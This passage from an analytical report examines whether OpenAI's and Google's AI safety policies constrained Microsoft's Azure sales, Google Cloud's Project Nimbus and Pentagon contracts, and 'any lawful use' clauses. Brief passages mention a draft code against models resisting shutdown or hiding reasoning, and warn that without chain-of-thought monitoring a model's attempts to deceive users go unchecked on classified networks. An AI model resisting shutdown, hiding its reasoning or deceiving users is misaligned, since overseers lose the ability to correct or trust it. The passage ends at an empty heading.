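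It is reasonable to suspect that commercial divisions are decoupled from safety policy, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. Differences in compliance between companies explain most of the measured results, and both the xAI case and Anthropic's rewrite can be explained without a sales team that ignored policy. The available measures could still be missing a lot, as Google's scores show. Wang and colleagues give Google as a whole 77 percent, and the Future of Life Institute gives DeepMind a C, but neither score would change if Google Cloud had left the company's published limits out of every contract it signed.

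## Did OpenAI's rules bind Microsoft?

A gap between the people who write safety rules and the people who sell the model is easier to see when they work for different companies. For several years, OpenAI wrote rules for its models while Microsoft sold the same models to its own customers. During that time, Microsoft twice did something that OpenAI's rules seemed to forbid, although it had agreed to only one of the two rules involved. It opened the models to the US government while OpenAI banned military use, and it reportedly tested an unreleased model on people in India before a safety board had approved it.

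### What the license let Microsoft do

OpenAI and Microsoft have worked together since 2019. By 2023 Microsoft had a license to use OpenAI's technology in Bing, Azure, Office and Windows, and a few of its teams had access to the models' code and weights, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Lokmat Times. Until April 2026, Microsoft also had an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. OpenAI also sold its models directly, but for most of that time customers who wanted them from a big cloud provider had to use Azure.

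Under this arrangement, Microsoft runs its own copies of the models and signs its own contracts with customers, rather than acting as OpenAI's sales agent. Those customers agree to Microsoft's code of conduct. OpenAI's usage policy could therefore bind an Azure customer only if the license obliged Microsoft to pass it on, or if Microsoft chose to put the same limits in its own terms. The companies' public descriptions of the license include no such obligation.

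### The Pentagon's experiments on Azure

In 2023 OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and its examples included weapons development and "military and warfare". That year The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the ban, given growing interest from the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies, but OpenAI would not say.

Microsoft made its Azure OpenAI service available to the US government in the same year. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed this to WIRED in March 2026 and said Microsoft's own terms of service applied. The spokesperson did not say when the Pentagon got access, but noted that the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025.

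The claim that the Pentagon experimented with the service in 2023 comes from WIRED's unnamed sources. The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure* relies on the WIRED report, so it is not a second source. Microsoft's confirmation makes the claim plausible, but many civilian agencies could have used the service too. Neither account describes what the Pentagon tried to do with the models, so officials may have been summarizing procurement documents or testing uses much closer to combat.

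### The January 2024 rewrite

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy. The new version told users not to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example of such harm. The change was part of a general rewrite that OpenAI said would make the policy clearer and more readable. OpenAI did not announce the change, and outsiders learned of it from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

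OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first described the new rule as broad and easy to grasp, but declined to say whether it covered all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to provide "the ability to have these discussions". The second explanation is more informative because Felix conceded in it that the old wording had hindered work OpenAI wanted to do.

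Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that replacing "military" with "weapons" might let OpenAI support military operations as long as nobody used its models to develop weapons, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, thought the new wording put legality ahead of safety, since much of warfare is lawful.

The January 2024 rewrite mattered most for OpenAI's direct sales. In June 2025 the company announced a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, and in 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified networks. The rewrite may not have changed anything on Azure. If only Microsoft's terms applied there, Azure's military customers didn't need OpenAI's permission before or after the rewrite. According to Fortune, Microsoft's partnership with Palantir to supply GPT-4 to defense agencies began in August 2024, when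 OpenAI had already removed its general ban on military use.

The old ban may not have worked well even where it clearly applied. Just after the rewrite, The Intercept looked through the custom chatbots on OpenAI's own service and found signs that military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork. Those users had agreed to OpenAI's terms, not Microsoft's. Some had probably started before January 10, though it is debatable whether using the chatbots for paperwork broke the rule.

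### The case that nobody broke the military ban

The Pentagon got the models from Microsoft under Microsoft's terms, so it had not agreed to OpenAI's usage policy. Microsoft had been a major defense contractor long before it sold OpenAI's models, and it had never promised to keep militaries off Azure. It does enforce its own rules, and in 2025 it cut off an Israeli military unit for breaking them.

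The wording of the ban gives OpenAI a second defense. The policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. A Pentagon official who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo creates no obvious risk of that kind. Unless someone shows that the 2023 experiments were more dangerous than this, the policy might have allowed them even if it had covered Azure.

On the public evidence, the contractual argument clears Microsoft. It also makes it hard to say that OpenAI broke a promise, but it does not excuse OpenAI for letting the public misunderstand the ban. The Intercept read the old text as ruling out any official use by the Department of Defense, which was the natural reading. OpenAI knew that Microsoft, its largest partner, sold the same models under different terms, and OpenAI could have added a sentence to the policy saying so.

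The evidence best supports the conclusion that OpenAI's policy did not cover customers who used its technology through Microsoft. Showing that a rule was ignored would require evidence that the license obliged Microsoft to impose OpenAI's policy on those customers. Nobody has reported an exception for the Pentagon either. OpenAI revised the rule for its direct customers in January 2024.

Whether the ban was also ineffective depends on its purpose. If OpenAI only wanted to avoid dealing with armies itself, the ban largely worked until the company changed its mind. But it had little chance of keeping militaries from using OpenAI's models, because Microsoft also had the right to sell them and already had the Pentagon as a customer.

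### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had helped to write the second rule. Microsoft (2023) described it in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. A policy archive dates the paper to October 26 of that year. Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they had set up in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and models that reached one had to go through the board "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment".

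For each review, staff from the two companies prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with results from adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The board also considered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, since a product such as a search engine can have filters and limits that the model alone lacks. According to the paper, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

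This was formally a release gate, but the paper does not explain what would happen if one company went ahead without the other. Microsoft had the weights on its own computers, so OpenAI could object to a launch but had no technical means of stopping it.

### The test in India

In November 2022, more than two months before Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing in the West, people in India complained on Microsoft's public question-and-answer forum about a strange chatbot. The complaints drew attention only after the launch in February 2023, when the chatbot called itself Sydney and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) and Futurism then found similar behavior in the Indian users' complaints. A Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had tested the chatbot before the launch.

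That left open which model the Indian users had been talking to and whether anyone had approved the test. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some colleagues thought Microsoft had put a newer GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The denial and the earlier statement could both be true if the chatbot ran on an older model.

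Investigations by The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker have since reported that the test used GPT-4 and lacked the joint board's approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* retells the Journal's account, as does *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The New Yorker's investigation, published in April 2026, was based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The magazine also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

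OpenAI's directors heard about "the breach" in India by accident, when an employee asked Tasha McCauley, then a director, whether she knew about it as she was leaving a board meeting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. The New Yorker also quoted Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "It just was kind of completely ignored".

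#### Whether a small test counts as a release

Microsoft could argue that the board's rule did not apply yet. Software companies routinely try unfinished products on a limited number of users, and the published rule concerns a model's first release or downstream deployment. The rule also applied only above certain capability thresholds, which the companies have not made public, so outsiders cannot check whether the model in India had reached one. The wording was published almost a year after the test, and the rule in force in November 2022 may have been looser or less settled.

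These points are reasonable, but people at OpenAI do not seem to have considered the case borderline. At least one employee called it a breach, and The New Yorker describes the missing review as required. The users in India were members of the public, so a review held after they started talking to the model is not a pre-release review. Microsoft's separate product review would not have been a substitute, because Microsoft's paper describes it as a later step.

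Microsoft therefore most likely ignored the rule. The evidence for this is stronger than in the CloudEx complaint against Google, where it is unclear whether the rule covered the conduct. It is still not proved, since the text of the 2022 rule is not public and most of the evidence is secondhand. Nobody has reported that the board or a senior executive waived the review. Microsoft may also have broken an agreement with OpenAI without breaking any promise to the public, because no description of the board was public until the following year.

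#### What the review was worth

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before the February launch, Semafor reported. Microsoft's 2023 paper likewise describes many rounds of testing before the limited preview of the new Bing. Yet the chatbot misbehaved in much the way the Indian users had described. Either the reviewers never saw those complaints, or they thought the behavior was acceptable in a preview.

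OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of launching so soon, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. If the required reviews did take place before February, the rule looks ineffective. The evidence for that is limited, because Sydney was more embarrassing than dangerous, and the joint board may have been looking mainly for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft later limited the length of conversations to stop the chatbot from drifting.

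### What witnesses said in Musk v. OpenAI

Testimony in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that OpenAI, too, may have tried to avoid the safety board. The clearest evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023, a year after the India test. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. Windows Central, recounting the earlier Wall Street Journal story, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that OpenAI's top lawyer contradicted Altman.

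Murati's account carries some weight because she gave it under oath and The Wall Street Journal had described a matching message from her files. It shows that Altman may have misstated the legal team's advice, but not that OpenAI released the model without a review, as Musk's lawyer alleged. David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, then testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer was asked to assume the allegation was true and had no evidence of his own.

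Some retellings conflate the episodes. In a version of the trial coverage on SarkariForms, McCauley testifies about the review of GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India, which seems to mix up the 2023 model with the 2022 test.

Hagey reports a third dispute about the board. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one. If so, Altman misreported the board's approvals, which is different from launching without approval but would have made an unapproved launch harder to notice.

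The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict does not settle what happened at the safety board. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission, and the judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### Whose safety rules govern Azure now

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced the latest version of their agreement on April 27, 2026, in nearly identical words. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure in most cases. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. The announcement contains nothing about usage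 policies, safety reviews or the Deployment Safety Board.

The nearest thing to a safety term appears in a summary of Microsoft's disclosures by the investor site Multibagg AI. According to the summary, Microsoft's rights extend to models developed after artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work), "with safety guardrails". The summary does not define the guardrails or name the company that decides whether they are adequate. By contrast, according to Lockwood, the October 2025 agreement assigned a panel to verify that such AI exists, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research depend on it.

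In practice, an Azure customer still deals with Microsoft's rules and monitoring. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) describes a separate draft code from September 2026 that would forbid models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The code covers the models Microsoft builds itself, so it does not settle whether OpenAI's rules bound Microsoft when it offered OpenAI's models.

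The public terms do not make clear whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets, whether either company can block a release by the other, or whether Microsoft has to tell OpenAI about a government customer. They also leave unclear whether OpenAI could make Microsoft withdraw a model from a customer whose use OpenAI forbids. The full contract may settle these questions, but a Microsoft salesperson would still need to know about the relevant clauses for them to affect a deal.

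OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and it already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud before the April agreement (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). It therefore has to settle the same questions with each provider. Because it no longer depends on a single company to reach cloud customers, it should have more power to insist on its own usage policy, if it chooses to.

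## Did Google's AI Principles bind Google Cloud?

OpenAI and Microsoft are separate companies, so the contract between them could leave out a safety rule that one of them follows. Google owns both Google DeepMind, which builds its Gemini models, and Google Cloud, which sells them. Google's management could order either one to follow the other's safety rules, so Google is a more direct test of whether one division's commitments apply to another.

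### The limit DeepMind's founders obtained

DeepMind was an independent London company until Google bought it in 2014. According to Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, the acquisition agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". The quotation comes from *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay by Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026. The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban had an end date, who could waive it, or what counted as DeepMind's technology.

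In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

Both promises covered only DeepMind, so Google Cloud could sell AI developed elsewhere in Google to an army without breaking either. That gap is much smaller now because the AI Google sells to the Pentagon is mainly Gemini, which DeepMind builds.

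### Project Maven and the 2018 Principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against Maven in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It published its AI Principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Google had no published rule against such work when it took on Maven.

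Google described the Principles as "concrete standards" that would "impact our business decisions", so it clearly meant them to apply to sales. But they did not ban military customers, and Google wrote that it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The list of excluded applications covered weapons, certain kinds of surveillance, and technology whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also covered technology likely to cause overall harm, but Google allowed itself to proceed if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Unlike the ban on weapons, that clause required a judgment in each case.

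The Principles did affect some of Google Cloud's decisions. In 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Turner (2026) attributes this to the Principles in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, though Google also said at the time that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications. In September 2020 a financial company wanted Google Cloud to build AI that would judge people's creditworthiness. The division thought this market could be worth billions of dollars a year, but its ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2021). Another customer wanted to measure callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice. Google declined because of the risk of racial or ethnic bias (Fortune, 2022).

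Google's own executives described the last two refusals and could choose which ones to mention, but the committee could evidently turn away business. Both projects involved custom AI, which Google Cloud's deal reviews were meant to cover. Frey explained that the reviewers could concentrate on unusual and custom uses because they had already examined the standard products in depth. This saves a lot of work because reviewers don't need to reassess the same translation tool for every customer, but they cannot account for future customers when they review a standard product.

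### Project Nimbus

Nimbus, the cloud contract that Google and Amazon won from Israel's government in 2021, strained this division of labor. Most of the AI was standard, but the customers included the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet). Reporters have seen confidential Google papers and Israeli government documents about the contract that partly conflict with Google's public statements.

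#### Google's internal papers

On December 10, 2020, two months after the vote on credit scoring, the Google lawyer Edward du Boulay emailed executives about Google's bid for Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel. If Google won, he wrote, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The government could change the contract unilaterally, and Google would have almost no ability to sue over breaches of the rules on permitted use. The email appears in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*.

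In a January 2021 risk report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*, Google's staff warned that its cloud services could be linked to "the facilitation of human rights violations", including in the West Bank. They expected to have "very limited visibility" into how the customers used the services. Google could not restrict what the ministries and the security agency moved onto its cloud, and customers could use the services for anything allowed by the law applying to them. The staff recommended that Google get additional assurances before going ahead, but it is unclear whether Google did so.

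Google had also hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy. The New York Times reviewed documents prepared for Google's executives, and Deccan Herald carried its story as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. BSR advised Google to withhold AI and machine learning tools from Israel's military and other sensitive customers, check that customers were using its services as intended, and write the AI Principles into the contract. The last recommendation implies that BSR did not expect the Principles to bind the customer unless they were in the contract.

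Google had withheld such tools from sensitive customers in other countries but not in Israel. The Israeli government did not add the Principles to the contract. According to Deccan Herald, it did accept that Google could suspend customers who violated the company's terms of service or acceptable use policy.

The Intercept reports that Google expected a data center built for Israel to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and companies such as the drug maker Teva. The New York Times reports expected revenue of $1.26 billion over seven years, including sales to local governments and some health care providers. The Intercept's figure probably covers the whole Israeli market, while the Times's covers only Nimbus. Of the $1.26 billion, Google expected $525 million, or about 42 percent, from the Ministry of Defense, and only $208 million from the rest of the central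 government. BSR's first recommendation would therefore have restricted what Google could sell to its largest expected customer.

The January report said that Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, would personally approve the contract, fully understanding and accepting the risks, before Google submitted its proposal. Google did not make Kurian available to The Intercept for comment.

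After Google won the contract, its staff wrote a second report that saw a "relatively low risk" of Israel violating the acceptable use policy, because they did not expect a government to post harmful content itself. The policy seems to have been aimed mainly at things like sexual imagery and computer viruses. If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation that favored the government would prevail. Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, and Google would have limited ability to leave.

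#### The Israeli government's documents

According to a 63-page overview of the contract on Israel's procurement website, the government adjusted the companies' service agreements, and these "Adjusted Terms of Service" are "the only terms that shall apply". The government may also use any service in the supplier's catalog in any way. Israel's Ministry of Finance told The Intercept that the adjusted terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with Google's usual ones.

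Shortly after the award, reporters asked a ministry lawyer whether the companies could end their service to the government, and the lawyer said the tender requirements did not allow it. This is hard to reconcile with the New York Times's report that Google had the right to suspend customers. Perhaps Google can suspend an account that spreads viruses but cannot stop serving a ministry altogether. The terms that would settle this are confidential.

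#### Google's public replies

Google has repeatedly described Nimbus as a contract for Israeli ministries that use its commercial cloud and agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also says Nimbus is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The internal papers support part of this description, since they describe the military and security work under Nimbus as unclassified and mention a separate contract for classified work. But "not directed at" describes Google's intent, and the Israeli overview sets no matching limit on what the government may do.

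At a staff meeting in October 2024, an employee asked how Google kept its Nimbus work consistent with the AI Principles. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered that everything on its public cloud was subject to the acceptable use policy and the terms of service. Those are rules for customers and are separate from the Principles, so he did not answer the question. Google told the New York Times that it has "a consistent process for reviewing" government contracts, including for compliance with the Principles. When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, a spokesperson repeated that Google had been very clear about the terms governing Nimbus and that nothing had changed.

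EFF wrote in 2026 that Google had repeatedly promised to answer its questions about Nimbus, but that EFF had seen no meaningful action after more than a year and a half.

#### What went wrong with Nimbus

The Principles most likely did not cover cloud sales such as the Nimbus contract. They restricted what Google would design or deploy, and the customer never agreed to them. Google Cloud's deal reviews were designed for custom AI, while Nimbus mainly offered tools from a catalog. Showing that Google ignored the Principles would require proof that it deployed its AI for a forbidden purpose under this contract, and no such proof is public.

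Kurian's approval looks like an exception, since Google had withheld AI tools from sensitive customers elsewhere. But that was an internal practice, and Google had not published a rule requiring it. The acceptable use policy was probably ineffective at preventing human rights abuses. Google's staff thought Israel was unlikely to violate the policy, but they also warned that Israel might use the cloud to violate people's rights.

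Google sold the Israeli military the tools that its consultant had advised it to withhold, and the good arguments in Google's defense do not justify or explain that decision. Google could not supervise its customers because few governments would let a foreign company inspect their data, a limit any cloud provider would have faced. Staff who write a risk report are also supposed to describe what could go wrong, and a company that commissions one is more careful than one that does not.

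The lawyers, policy staff and consultants raised the relevant problems with Nimbus in time, and their warnings reached the executives responsible. But they could only advise, and the person who approved the contract ran the division that would earn the revenue. Nimbus therefore doesn't look like the muddling through that Crilly and colleagues described, in which head office does not know what its local managers are doing.

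### The 2024 letter from DeepMind staff

In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter to ask Google to end its military contracts. TIME reported in August that they wanted an investigation into whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud. They also wanted Google to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology and create a governance body to prevent such use in the future. TIME's sources said Google had done none of this by then. Google sent the magazine a statement about Nimbus identical to the one it had given Wired a month earlier.

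The letter shows that people in the laboratory believed limits applied to their work and could not find out whether the cloud division observed them, but it does not show that Google had broken a rule. They had good reason to ask, since Google Cloud received the disputed CloudEx request for help in recognizing soldiers in aerial video in July 2024. A governance body of the kind they proposed would have given the laboratory a say in sales.

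### The removal of the weapons and surveillance pledges

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the list of excluded applications with general commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. They wrote that Google would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess each piece of work by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

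Google used almost the same test in 2018, weighing benefits against risks, but only for technology that might cause overall harm. Since 2025, its Principles have allowed it to judge weapons and surveillance work the same way. Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". That is defensible if he meant the general method, but as Turner points out, Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans.

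In the announcement, Google also made Google Cloud's old distinction between custom and standard work part of its new approach. It would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". This had been one of several factors in 2018, when the bans still applied as well.

Google deleted the bans from its AI Principles before its largest agreements to supply AI to the Pentagon, so those agreements cannot have broken them. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published a year after the change, describes reviews before models and products launch, including a DeepMind forum that approves model releases. Its overview of governance does not mention any review of individual customers' contracts, and it mentions monitoring for misuse only in consumer products.

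### The 2026 classified agreement

In July 2025 Google announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on some of the contract paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. Google and three other developers agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included improving "military advantage". In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a chatbot service based on Gemini, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's three million staff to use on unclassified networks.

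In late April 2026, Google agreed to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". By then the Pentagon was demanding such terms from all its AI suppliers.

#### The reported terms

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the deal's wording, which The Information first reported. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

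Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that the deal gave no contractual guarantee against mass surveillance (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). On Bullock's reading, Google has to remove any technical safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. Google has confirmed that the contract exists but has not commented on its details, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. In September 2026 Biddle was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified-network paperwork, so the analysis rests on reported extracts.

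#### The staff campaign

The day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse it. They asked Google to reject all classified work because the company could not see how anyone used its models on a network cut off from the internet. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The number of signatories soon passed 600, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan a week later that it had reached about a thousand.

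Turner signed the letter but had also written a less sweeping 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body that included Google Cloud. He sent it to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. They passed Turner on to more junior colleagues and never gave him an assessment. Throughout March, senior managers had assured him that the leadership would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. Turner learned of the agreement late at night from a group chat. This account gives only one side, though the researcher who spoke to Nolan also said that Google had never clearly told its staff about the contract.

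Several employees have resigned over the agreement, including René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, who wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions the staff protests among the pressures on Google, along with delayed models and departing researchers, but does not report that the protests caused the change.

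#### Google's defense

A Google spokesperson told Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*) that the company remained committed to the "consensus" that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a memo to staff, Google said it "proudly" works with the US military. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms.

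Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting only API access, meaning that its software sends requests to a standard model and Google builds nothing special for it. With an ordinary customer, Google could also check the requests. Turner thinks that on a classified network the model probably runs on servers inside the government's own facilities, where Google can't see anything. This is a guess about the technical setup, but such networks are usually isolated.

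#### How the agreement compares with Google's commitments

Google had withdrawn its bans on weapons and surveillance 14 months earlier, so the agreement is mainly a case of a revised rule. The promise to adjust safety filters on request may also be a granted exception, because it lets one customer change protections that apply to others. The revised Principles still require Google to judge whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. As Turner argues, it is hard to see how Google can judge this for uses it will never learn about, so for this agreement the new test looks close to an ineffective rule.

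DeepMind's older promises are harder to assess. If the 2014 limit was still in force, Google ignored it by supplying Gemini for classified military work. But Google and DeepMind may have ended the limit years ago, which would mean they revised it rather than ignored it. Turner considers the 2018 weapons pledge broken too. A defender could answer that selling a general model to an army does not amount to supporting autonomous weapons, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone. The models could still help plan or develop such weapons, but no public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini for this, so a breach is unproved.

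DeepMind's safety framework also has a gap. It discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, which can reveal an attempt to deceive users. Turner warns that nobody with the right training will do this monitoring on a classified network unless the military arranges it. The network may therefore lack a safeguard against misbehavior by the model, which both Google and the Pentagon have an interest in preventing.

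### Why Google left the drone contest

Google had already turned down a different kind of military work. On February 11, 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It had submitted its proposal a few weeks earlier, and the proposal was among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records its reporters had seen. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson added that it wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

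The review may not have caused the decision, and Google may really have lacked the staff. But if the review was decisive, Google's ethics process could still stop a military project a year after the company deleted its ban on weapons.

The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that the drone contest required custom work and the classified agreement did not. Most of the other known cases fit this pattern.

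| Deal | What Google would supply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Custom AI for drone footage | Google let the contract expire after protests |
| $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, 2018 | General cloud services | Google dropped its bid |
| Credit scoring, 2020 | Custom AI | Google declined |
| Measuring callers' stress, reported 2022 | Custom AI | Google declined |
| Project Nimbus, 2021 | Mostly standard cloud and AI tools | Google signed |
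| Drone-swarm contest, 2026 | Custom voice control | Google withdrew |
| Classified use of Gemini, 2026 | A standard model with adjustable filters | Google signed |

Reviewers can see the purpose of custom work, such as software for controlling drone swarms, but they have nothing specific to object to in a contract that covers every lawful purpose. The distinction also has a moral basis, since a company that builds a weapon's controls is more responsible for the result than one that sells a general tool. But as general models become more capable, customers need less custom work. A military that can adapt Gemini itself does not have to ask Google to build anything, so a review like the one that stopped the drone project would not take place.

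The $10 billion contract does not fit the pattern. Google withdrew its bid to provide general cloud services partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with its Principles. That uncertainty was at least as great with Nimbus and the classified agreement, but the pressure on the company had changed. In 2018 the Maven protests were only months old. By 2026 some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, according to a New York Times report quoted by Turner, and the government had threatened Anthropic for insisting on limits. Google had less to lose by withdrawing in 2018, when several other companies were competing for the contract.

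Nobody has reported whether Google's ethics reviewers examined the classified agreement. If they did not, Google left its largest military risks outside the process that caught a smaller one. If they reviewed and approved it, they must have concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed risks they could not observe.

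## What happened to safety limits in Pentagon contracts?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use its AI for any lawful government purpose, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. OpenAI accepted the same demand hours later and published parts of its contract to show that its own safety limits had survived. Google agreed to the same terms for Gemini in April. Anthropic's lawsuits have made emails and internal memos public, so outsiders know far more about this dispute than about most sales of AI to governments.

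### The "any lawful use" clause

An "any lawful use" clause lets a government customer use a model for any legal purpose, even if the developer's own limits would forbid it. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for one in fall 2025, while they were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to chatbots. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (as the secretary of defense is now called), ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

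Under such a clause, the military still has to obey the law, but the developer can no longer forbid anything the law allows. Government lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, and few outsiders can challenge their judgment on classified work. The clause matters most where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine such data into profiles of millions of people, and a developer that had accepted the clause without exceptions would have no contractual right to object.

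Google and xAI accepted the clause for GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from their models, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). If those restrictions were part of xAI's published rules, removing them was a granted exception. xAI later agreed to supply its Grok model for classified work. OpenAI accepted the clause for GenAI.mil after months of debate about whether its employees would tolerate it, but it supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use. That model keeps its usual refusals, so it can refuse a request that the contract allows.

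### Claude on classified networks

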